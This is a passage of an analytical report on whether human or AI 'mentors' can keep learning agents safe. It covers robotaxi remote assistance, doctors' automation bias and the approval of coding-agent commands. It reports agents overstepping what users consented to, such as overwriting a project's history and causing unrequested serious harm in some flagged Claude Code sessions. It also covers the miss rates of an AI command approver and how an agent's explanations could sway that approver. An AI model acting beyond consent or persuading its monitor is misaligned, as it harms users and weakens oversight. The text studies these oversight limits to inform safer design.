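Suppose a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision. The chance of getting through $T$ decisions is then

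$$(1-10^{-6})^T\approx e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000}$$

The table lists this next to the bound on the risk the agent adds. That bound applies to situations that lie on a line, and it shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Decisions | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Bound on the agent's added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 2% |

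A longer horizon brings the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe closer to the mentor's, but it also lowers the mentor's chance. At ten million decisions, the mentor's chance is only 0.005%, so even an agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would fall just 0.005 percentage points short. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee "becomes trivial" in such a case.

They reply that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They also note that their bounds include rates, so designers can calculate how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. A hospital could use that calculation to limit a dosing system to ten thousand decisions before a review.

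For a mentor to have a 99% chance of making a million decisions without a catastrophe, the risk per decision must be at most about one in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 300 million decisions without a catastrophe, so over long horizons the assumption that the mentor acts safely is much easier to refute than to confirm.

The arithmetic also depends on whether the mentor's errors are habits or random slips. The theorems treat the mentor's policy as fixed, which makes every error a habit. If a doctor always overlooks one drug interaction, an agent that learns from this doctor will overlook it too. Suppose instead that the doctor has a one-in-a-million chance of a random slip on each answer. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is about 0.1%, however many patients the agent later treats. But because the agent stores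 the doctor's answers, a single slip could affect every similar patient it treats afterward.

### Acting, answering and approving

In the theorems, the mentor answers every query with the action they would take. Deployed systems often ask for information or permission instead. A robotaxi may ask a remote worker a factual question and then choose its own manoeuvre, and a coding agent may propose a command and ask for permission to run it.

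A person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Someone who always stops for school buses when driving may still misread a bus's lights on a video feed, or approve a bad manoeuvre that a computer proposes. But the theorems use a single mentor policy, $\pi^m$, to represent acting, answering and approving.

The proof relies only on the mentor's ability to act. After a factual question, the risk also depends on what the agent does with the answer. After a request for permission, it depends on what the agent proposes:

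$$\text{risk per request}=\Pr(\text{dangerous proposal})\times\Pr(\text{mentor approves it}\mid\text{dangerous})$$

The same mentor can therefore be safe with a careful agent and unsafe with a reckless one. Such a mentor doesn't have a policy as the theorems define it, because what happens after a query depends on the agent's proposal as well as the situation.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistance worker gave a wrong answer to a factual question from a Waymo robotaxi. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the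 other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

The Waymo took the safe action before it asked the worker, and it abandoned that action after the worker answered. The worker may well be a good driver who would have stopped at the scene. But five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a mentor who drove like the others on that street would have acted unsafely as well as answered wrongly.

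The remote worker does not explain all of the illegal passes. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo said a software issue had contributed to vehicles driving on after slowing or stopping for a bus.

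Companies that run driverless vehicles say that a bad answer should not matter, because the vehicle can reject it. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote workers. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's remote staff suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes, and the company says that its vehicles must validate whatever the staff send. Waymo told the senator that its system can reject advice and refuses unsafe paths, and that it tests the system before every software release. It gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

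*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies, notes that every company gave this assurance and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on it. Waymo's statement about paths could still be accurate. A vehicle can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. It can't check an answer about the bus's signals in the same way, because it asked about them when its sensors had left it unsure. The ability to reject advice therefore protects less against errors on the points where the vehicle needs help than against errors it could have detected alone.

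Markey's staff also ask whether the worker held a US driver's licence. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to hold a local licence instead. A licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it is little evidence of how often they misread a bus's lights on a screen. Waymo would need to know that error rate for the theorems to apply, and no company has published one.

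### Doctors who see wrong advice

When a clinical system asks a doctor to confirm a proposed diagnosis or dose, it relies on the doctor's ability to judge the proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, weakens that ability.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were given the original recommendations, and half were given a version in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave average scores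 of 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. However, both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the gap may come from the second group missing out on good advice, not from harm caused by the errors.

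In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

The physicians also rated whether the sources supported the system's answer. When the physician had started out right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the misleading citations may have come with harder questions. Still, the difference is large and suggests that a physician's reliability as a mentor depends on how persuasively the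 agent presents a mistake.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports still larger effects in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below baseline.

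A guarantee over thousands of decisions requires a mentor who almost never approves a dangerous proposal. Doctors in these studies accepted wrong advice far too often to meet that standard, although most of these errors would not be catastrophic, and answering exam questions differs from treating patients. The assumption that the mentor acts safely is more plausible if the doctor chooses the dose before seeing the system's proposal, which is also the kind of query the theorems describe.

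### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents ask for permission so often that companies can measure how people respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, though people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

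To measure errors directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and people may take more care with a database they would have to rebuild. But commands this obviously dangerous should have been easier to catch than most real errors.

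Anthropic now lets a second AI model approve commands by default. This approver blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in long sessions. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a project runs 10,000 commands, the chance that no dangerous command gets through is about 42% with approvers as reliable as the testers and about 90% with the AI approver.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI approver. Users chose their own approval mode, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the gap.

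Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the approver. That version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the approver had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the approver took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using the approver in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

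An AI approver is thus a better mentor than a distracted person, but it still falls far short of the mentor the theorems assume. With a miss rate of 11%, a 99% chance of getting through a million commands without approving a dangerous one would require an agent that is already nearly safe, proposing a dangerous command less than once in about 11 million.

### When the agent is more skilled than its mentor

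Matching a mentor is a poor goal for an agent that is already better. Waymo states that over 127 million miles its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Each physician handled six cases in randomized order: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Physicians did better with AI than without, but still scored below leading models working alone.

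The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues would limit how much such an agent could improve on the mentor. It cuts the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor, even when the mentor is wrong. Under local generalization, when the agent departs from the mentor without asking, its action can also be at most $L\varepsilon$ safer or more dangerous than the mentor's.

A mentor who is less skilled than the agent overall can still be worth asking, because the agent asks only about some situations. Suppose that 1% of decisions are unfamiliar to the agent. Its risk of catastrophe per decision is one in 100,000 on those and one in 100 million on the rest, while the mentor's is one in a million on all of them. On average, the mentor is about nine times as dangerous as the agent. Over a million decisions, the mentor has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent alone has a 90% chance.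 An agent that follows the mentor on the unfamiliar 1% and its own judgement elsewhere has a 98% chance. A guarantee that this combination has at least an almost 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe would be true, but it would give no reason to prefer the combination to the agent alone.

We therefore need to compare the mentor with the agent in the situations where the agent asks for help. Waymo's crash figures average over all driving, so they don't allow this comparison. Wu and colleagues come closer, finding that physicians often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. If the physicians had added all the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the AI's, so the physicians knew things that the AI had missed.

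Kosoy's theorem suits this case better because its agent can outperform the mentor. But the theorem requires a mentor who never enters a trap, and a worker who sometimes allows a vehicle to pass a loading school bus may not meet that condition.

### Asking better questions

Designers can avoid some of these errors by having the agent ask the mentor for an action before showing its own proposal, so that the proposal can't influence the answer. The evidence that this helps in practice is mixed. In a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but neither reliably beat the AI alone.

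Another option is to hide the agent's arguments. Anthropic's approver sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The engineers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the approver into a bad decision, and the approver did worse on their test of overreaching actions when they restored both the explanations and the results. Chanda and colleagues' findings on citations suggest that hiding the agent's arguments might help human mentors too. But the approver loses context. If the agent wants to delete a job, for instance, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

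A system can also require more evidence before acting on the answer that would be more dangerous if wrong. In Austin, a wrong "Yes" would have delayed the Waymo, while a wrong "No" put children at risk. The vehicle could have accepted "Yes" at once and treated "No" as a reason to look again or ask a second person. This makes the system slower and means it asks more questions, but it doesn't require a better mentor.

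### Using several mentors

If two approvers each miss 10% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same commands, 10% still get past both.

The real approvers in Anthropic's experiment were far from independent. The AI approver missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the AI's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, but they caught only 6. Using both approvers would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

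Wu and colleagues tested teams of AI models on their medical cases. In some teams, a model reviewed its own answer, while in others, one model revised another's work or a final model combined several independent answers. Teams did not always do better than the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong model making the final review. Mixing models from different companies worked better than having one company's models review themselves, which suggests that models from different companies make partly different errors. Claude Code's approver is itself a Claude model, so it may share some of the coding agent's blind spots. Multiple mentors may also disagree, a problem the theorems avoid by assuming a single fixed policy.

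### Allowing for the mentor's errors

An algorithm can estimate how often its mentor is wrong instead of looking for a better one. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study a learner that repeatedly chooses among fixed options and sees an expert's results, but not the expert's choices. A trusting learner assumes that all the expert's results come from the best option. If the expert errs only occasionally, this learner still finds the best option, though more slowly. If enough of the results are misleading, it settles on a bad option and becomes "confidently wrong", and its regret grows in proportion to the horizon.

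Their remedy is for the learner to hold beliefs about both the expert's policy and the options. In each round, it learns from either the expert's result or its own, whichever it expects to be more informative about which option is best. The method assumes that the expert's policy is fixed and that the expert can't invent results. The learner must also be free to try options itself, because that is how it can discover that the expert is unreliable, but in Heaven or Hell one such trial could be fatal.

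Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, correct the expert's answers before using them. A forecaster who is always two degrees too high becomes useful once the learner subtracts two. Their learner chooses an expert and fixes a correction before it sees the answer, and then predicts

$$\hat Y=M+\Delta(M-h)$$

where $M$ is the expert's answer, $h$ is the learner's own prediction, and $\Delta$ is a correction learned from past errors. They prove that regret grows only as about $\sqrt{T}\log T$, measured against the best choice of expert and correction that their model allows. On four streams of data, three of them based on real weather records, the method had lower costs than seven others that used the experts' answers unchanged. On one of the weather streams, its average cost was 3.73, against 4.02 for the next best.

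The proof assumes that the true outcome is revealed after every round, that the size of any error is limited, and that asking the expert does not change the environment. Weather forecasting meets these conditions. A dosing system may learn that a correction was wrong only when a patient bleeds, and sublinear regret can still allow many such bleeds. The correction also works only if the expert's errors follow a consistent pattern, which a tired worker's random slips do not.

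A simpler use of the same idea needs only the mentor's error rate. Suppose the Waymo had been 90% sure that the bus's signals were active, and that remote workers answer this question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals were active is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx16\%$$

A vehicle that made this calculation would have had good reason to stay where it was. The error rate has to be measured safely, and Anthropic's experiment shows one way to do that. Its testers could approve a dangerous command without anything happening, because the command existed only as text. A robotaxi operator could likewise mix recorded scenes with known answers into its remote workers' queue. A few thousand such scenes would be enough to measure an error rate of 2%, but only for the kinds of scene the operator had thought to include.

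## Whether the mentor can answer in time

Even a mentor who always knows the safe action can't help if the answer arrives after the agent has had to act. The theorems assume this never happens. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the next situation appears only after the agent has seen any answer and acted, so the mentor can take any amount of time to reply. The model also has only one agent, so the mentor never gets two questions at once.

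### What a late answer costs

In the standard learning model that Plaut and colleagues start from, the learner sees the answer only after acting. That is enough for learning, because the answer still improves later predictions. But the safety proof requires the answer before the learner acts, so that the mentor's action can replace a mistaken proposal.

Suppose a share $p$ of answers comes too late, and the agent then takes its own proposed action. In the worst case, each such mistake is fatal. If delays are unrelated to mistakes, the bound becomes

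$$\text{added risk}\;\le\;(L\varepsilon+p)\times(\text{number of mistakes})$$

With $L=1$, a threshold of $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 30 mistakes, the bound is three percentage points if every answer is on time, but 33 points if one answer in 100 is late. The bound stays near three points only if the share of late answers is at most about $L\varepsilon$, which here is one in 1,000.

Delays may well be related to mistakes, though. If something unusual happens to many agents at once, the mentor is busiest just when the agents' proposals are least reliable.

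### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should cross, and they wait for the reply.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) states that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

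The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which the regulator defines as stops that a car can't end without outside help. But over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that not all the stops involved dark signals, since congestion and erratic drivers also held cars up. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

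The stops still did harm. SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, summarizes a city hearing held the following March. At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. (SFCTA also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, as only 829 vehicles were in the area.)

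Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The theorems support that reading, because the cars did roughly what the algorithm prescribes. They asked when unsure and acted on the answer, but the assumption that the answer would come promptly did not hold.

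The power cut also disabled cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests, not lost connections, but a single event can both prompt agents to ask more questions and cut them off from the mentor. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and an answer to the second car in a line is useless until the first car moves. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes this blocking as a problem for any system that treats each car as independent.

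### Why a low average says little about the peak

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo doesn't publish how long an assistant spends on a request, so the table below uses three assumed values.

The figures for an ordinary day assume that each of the 3,000 vehicles requests help once an hour. Those for the power cut assume that 829 cars request help at the same moment and that all 70 assistants answer only those cars. The last column also assumes that each car reaches another dark traffic signal two minutes after every answer and requests help again.

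| Time per answer | Assistants busy on an ordinary day | Wait for the last of 829 cars | Wait at each later signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 of 70 | 2 minutes | almost none |
| 30 seconds | 25 of 70 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 50 of 70 | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |

This calculation shows how a team with plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day can fall minutes behind. At 30 seconds per answer, 45 of the 70 assistants are normally idle, yet in the power cut each car would spend about two-thirds of its time waiting. The calculation does not reconstruct the actual event, in which the cars crossed many dark signals without asking and the assistants had other cities to serve.

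Such an event would barely change the average query rate. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each ask one question an hour asks about 26 million a year. If each of the 829 cars asked ten extra questions, the annual total would rise by 8,290, or 0.03%. The theorems bound only the total number of queries over the horizon, so an agent could meet that bound while asking most of its questions in the same hour as every other agent. Cars that run the same software are especially likely to ask at the same time, because a situation that is unfamiliar to one is usually unfamiliar to the others.

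Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. One human judgement then replaces hundreds of separate answers, which works if the requests are alike. During the power cut, however, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that sends fewer requests has fewer chances to learn that police are directing traffic at its own junction.

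Another approach is to limit the number of agents. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This addresses the problem directly, but a company has to act faster than the queue grows. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

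The number of vehicles that might ask for help at once is also growing. Waymo operated in six US cities in February. By August it was deploying cars in 15, and they kept encountering situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Spreading a fleet over more cities reduces the share that any one power cut can affect, but a faulty software update could still reach every car.

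### What the companies disclosed

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the seven companies in its inquiry about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a vehicle and an assistant. Waymo gave one-way medians of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, Nuro 200, and Motional 300 from the vehicle to the assistant and 80 in the other direction. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

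Senator Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and note that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. Transmission is the smaller part of the delay in remote advice, however. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from request to answer, including the assistant's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds and about 70 metres in five seconds.

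An average of a few seconds also allows for very long waits on one evening in December. Outsiders can't judge how likely such waits are without knowing how often vehicles request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Waymo told the senator that the figures are trade secrets and that requests per mile have fallen materially. At the San Francisco hearing, its representatives also declined to give the ratio of assistants to vehicles, although its February figures allow a rough estimate.

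Waymo writes that its vehicles resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an assistant answers, so the number of requests would overstate how much the cars depend on their mentors. A car that gets a better view while it waits may no longer need the answer, but the theorems don't cover its choice to act without one, because their agent always receives the answer before it acts.

### Decisions that can't wait

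Waymo says that its cars avoid collisions on their own and that their requests for help are not designed for that purpose. The other companies describe a similar division. Interiano writes that if no assistant responds, one of Aurora's trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. These designs don't require a prompt answer, but they rely on a separate assumption that stopping is safe.

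The mentor assumption fails for split-second decisions. If a child runs into the road, nobody can answer the car's query in time. A guarantee for the whole car would have to cover such decisions another way, for example by proving that the braking system is safe without a mentor's help.

Replacing the human with a fast AI model would relax this limit but not remove it. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) studies models that operate computers through the screen, and compares 19 documented time limits, from double-clicks to login codes, with a model that needs roughly 0.6 to 0.7 seconds to look at the screen and react. The model was too slow or unreliable for limits under one second, had little time to spare for limits between one and ten seconds, and had enough time for longer ones. For the shortest limits, only answers computed in advance arrived in time. A mentor could similarly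 approve a rule in advance, such as "brake if someone steps out", but somebody would have to foresee the situation.

#### When the situation changes during the wait

Between these extremes, the theorem's own assumptions suggest how much delay is tolerable. Suppose the situation drifts by a distance $v$ each second and the answer takes $w$ seconds. The mentor's answer then applies to a situation about $vw$ away from the present one. By local generalization, using it costs at most $Lvw$ in safety, just as reusing a stored answer from that distance would. Over $Q$ queries,

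$$\text{risk from outdated answers}\;\le\;Q\,L\,v\,w$$

This bound covers only the final action, so whatever the agent does while waiting must also be safe. With $L=1$ and 1,000 queries, the drift per wait must be at most 0.00001 to keep the extra risk below one percentage point. That is one hundredth of the 0.001 threshold in the earlier example, because an outdated answer can do harm at every query, not only when the agent's proposal is mistaken. If nothing changes during the wait, the drift is zero however long the mentor takes.

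### Doctors who supervise several systems

Plaut and colleagues suggest having a human doctor oversee AI surgeons and take over in difficult moments. Whether the doctor could answer in time depends on the task and on how many operations they cover. A routine dose can often wait until a pharmacist is free, but heavy bleeding during surgery can't.

Suppose each operation needs the doctor's attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the doctor covers three operations, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the other two already needs the doctor when a request arrives. With ten operations, the chance is 37%. The doctor would be free often enough to advise on a routine choice, but not to handle an emergency.

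Reviewers of a dosing system have more time to answer, but they could still receive more alerts than they can handle. Suppose the system covers 2,000 patients a day and alerts a pharmacist about 2% of them. At five minutes per alert, the reviews take a little over three hours. If the laboratory then changes its measuring method and every patient's values look unfamiliar, the system sends alerts about all 2,000, which take 167 hours to review. The hospital could have doctors prescribe without the system, but only if it has kept enough staff to do so. Rushing through the alerts would make the answers faster but unsafe. The testers of Claude Code caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

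### Coding agents can usually wait

A coding agent that pauses before resetting a database usually loses only time. The files and the database stay much as they were, so an answer the next morning is about as good as an immediate one. Many other software agents can also wait. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied 20 deployed systems in detail and found that 15 tolerated long processing times. Some agents collected requests into hourly or overnight batches. The other five systems needed real-time responses. Developers of voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation, named delay as their biggest challenge.

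People keep coding agents waiting. *TraceLab* (2026) finds a median gap of 1.4 minutes before the user's next message. One gap in ten exceeds 20.6 minutes, and one in a hundred exceeds 13.9 hours. Together, the gaps account for 92.3% of session time. They include periods after the agent had finished its task, so they overstate how long agents wait for answers, but they show that delays of hours occur in ordinary use.

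Review of finished work can be slow too. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that agent-proposed changes that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to be merged into the project. Of all merged changes, 57.7% were merged within six minutes, but a quick approval doesn't necessarily mean the mentor was paying attention.

Most stretches of uninterrupted work are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes in sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Users may be watching during these stretches, so the figures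 are an upper limit on how long the agent goes without supervision.

The two studies differ on how often the agent asks. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It also stops more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, it asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The difference may be due to who the users were. Even a mentor who would answer within minutes provides no protection if the agent doesn't ask.

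Asking only before irreversible actions would take little time. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The agent would then pause about once every 125 actions, if it could recognize the irreversible ones. The assumption that the world stays the same while the agent waits for an answer is therefore realistic for much software work, but not for repairing a live service during an outage, when customers lose more with every minute of delay.

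Users can also decide that it isn't worth making the agent wait for approval. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from answering questions beforehand to stepping in afterwards, which is enough to correct a bad edit but too late to stop an email that has already been sent.

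## Whether the mentor's behaviour can be learned

A safe and prompt answer from the mentor settles only one decision. To ask less often over time, the agent has to predict what the mentor would do at the decisions it doesn't ask about, and the safety proof requires wrong predictions to stay rare. The theorems therefore assume that the mentor follows one fixed rule that depends only on what the agent observes, and that this rule belongs to a known policy class that is not too complex. For most classes of interest, they also assume that the situations the agent faces are partly random.

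### Mentors who contradict themselves

Plaut and colleagues point out that if a fresh coin toss decides the correct action each time, no learner can do better than guess. Real mentors are more consistent, and studies that show people the same case twice measure how consistent they are. Whenever the two answers differ, any fixed rule gets at least one of them wrong. So if a mentor changes their answer on 4% of repeated cases, the agent can't predict their answers with an error rate below 2%, however long it learns.

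Specialists who apply a written rule have roughly the same rate. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) describes courses that taught 751 pathologists to estimate the share of a tumour's cells that carry a certain stain, which helps doctors decide who receives an immunotherapy drug. In the two-day courses, the pathologists scored 15 cases again on the second day under new labels. Of 4,441 repeat scores, 4.1% moved across the 1% cut-off and 8.6% moved across the 50% cut-off. The organizers had chosen many cases close to the cut-offs, so scores in everyday practice are probably more consistent.

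Judgements without a precise rule vary more. In *A computed tomography based survey study* (Pieroh, Hohmann and colleagues, 2022), 13 surgeons looked at scans of 60 pelvic fractures three times, at least two weeks apart, and decided each time whether to operate. The surgeons' agreement with their own earlier decisions, measured by kappa, was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Since they favoured surgery in about half the cases, this means that they changed their minds on roughly 23% of repeats, and any fixed rule would mispredict at least about 11% of their decisions.

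Even the pathologists' 2% is more than the proof allows. Over a million decisions it is 20,000 mistakes, whereas the theorem allows about 140 for a policy class of VC dimension 10 if the mentor always answers (ignoring constants). With that many mistakes and $L=1$, keeping the added risk to three percentage points would require a threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0.0000015, and covering even a line of length 1 that finely could take about 670,000 questions. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the mistakes and the questions both grow in proportion to it.

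The calculation is too strict because it treats every contradiction as potentially harmful. A warehouse worker who steers a robot left around a pillar on Monday and right on Tuesday is inconsistent, but both routes are safe. If local generalization is extended to such a mentor, it requires the two answers to be equally safe, because the situations are at distance zero from each other. Some of the surgeons' changes of mind may also be between two reasonable treatments. A designer could then accept an unpredictable mentor, but would have to show that the mentor is inconsistent only where the choice doesn't affect safety.

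An AI mentor can also give different answers to the same case. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) compares readers of heart tracings, including earlier general-purpose models that read each tracing five times. Agreement across the five runs (kappa) was 0.49 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro. A specialized neural network in the same study always gives the same output for the same tracing, so it satisfies the fixed-rule assumption until someone updates it. Among human readers, kappa was 0.40 between five emergency specialists and 0.09 between five trainees.

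### When several people share the job

In a hospital, the mentor is usually whichever doctor is on duty. In *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020) asked 86 French stroke doctors which of the same 41 patients should have a clot removed through a catheter. Among the neurologists, one chose removal for 30% of the patients and another for 90%. In more than a third of the cases, at least a third of the doctors disagreed with the rest. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline patients, but every doctor saw the same facts and images, so the doctors must have been applying different rules.

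Prescribing habits also differ between countries. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (2025), a review, reports that herbal remedies made up from 0% to 40% of prescriptions for enlarged prostates across European countries, although the disease is about equally common in each and the guidelines are similar. An agent that learned from doctors in one country would often mispredict what doctors in another would prescribe.

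*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tests how such differences affect a learner. Eleven intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital used the same six measurements to rate how ill the patient was in each of 60 cases, on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven models on 2,600 cases from another database. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, averaged 0.255. A hospital's agent would therefore behave quite differently depending on which consultant it was trained on.

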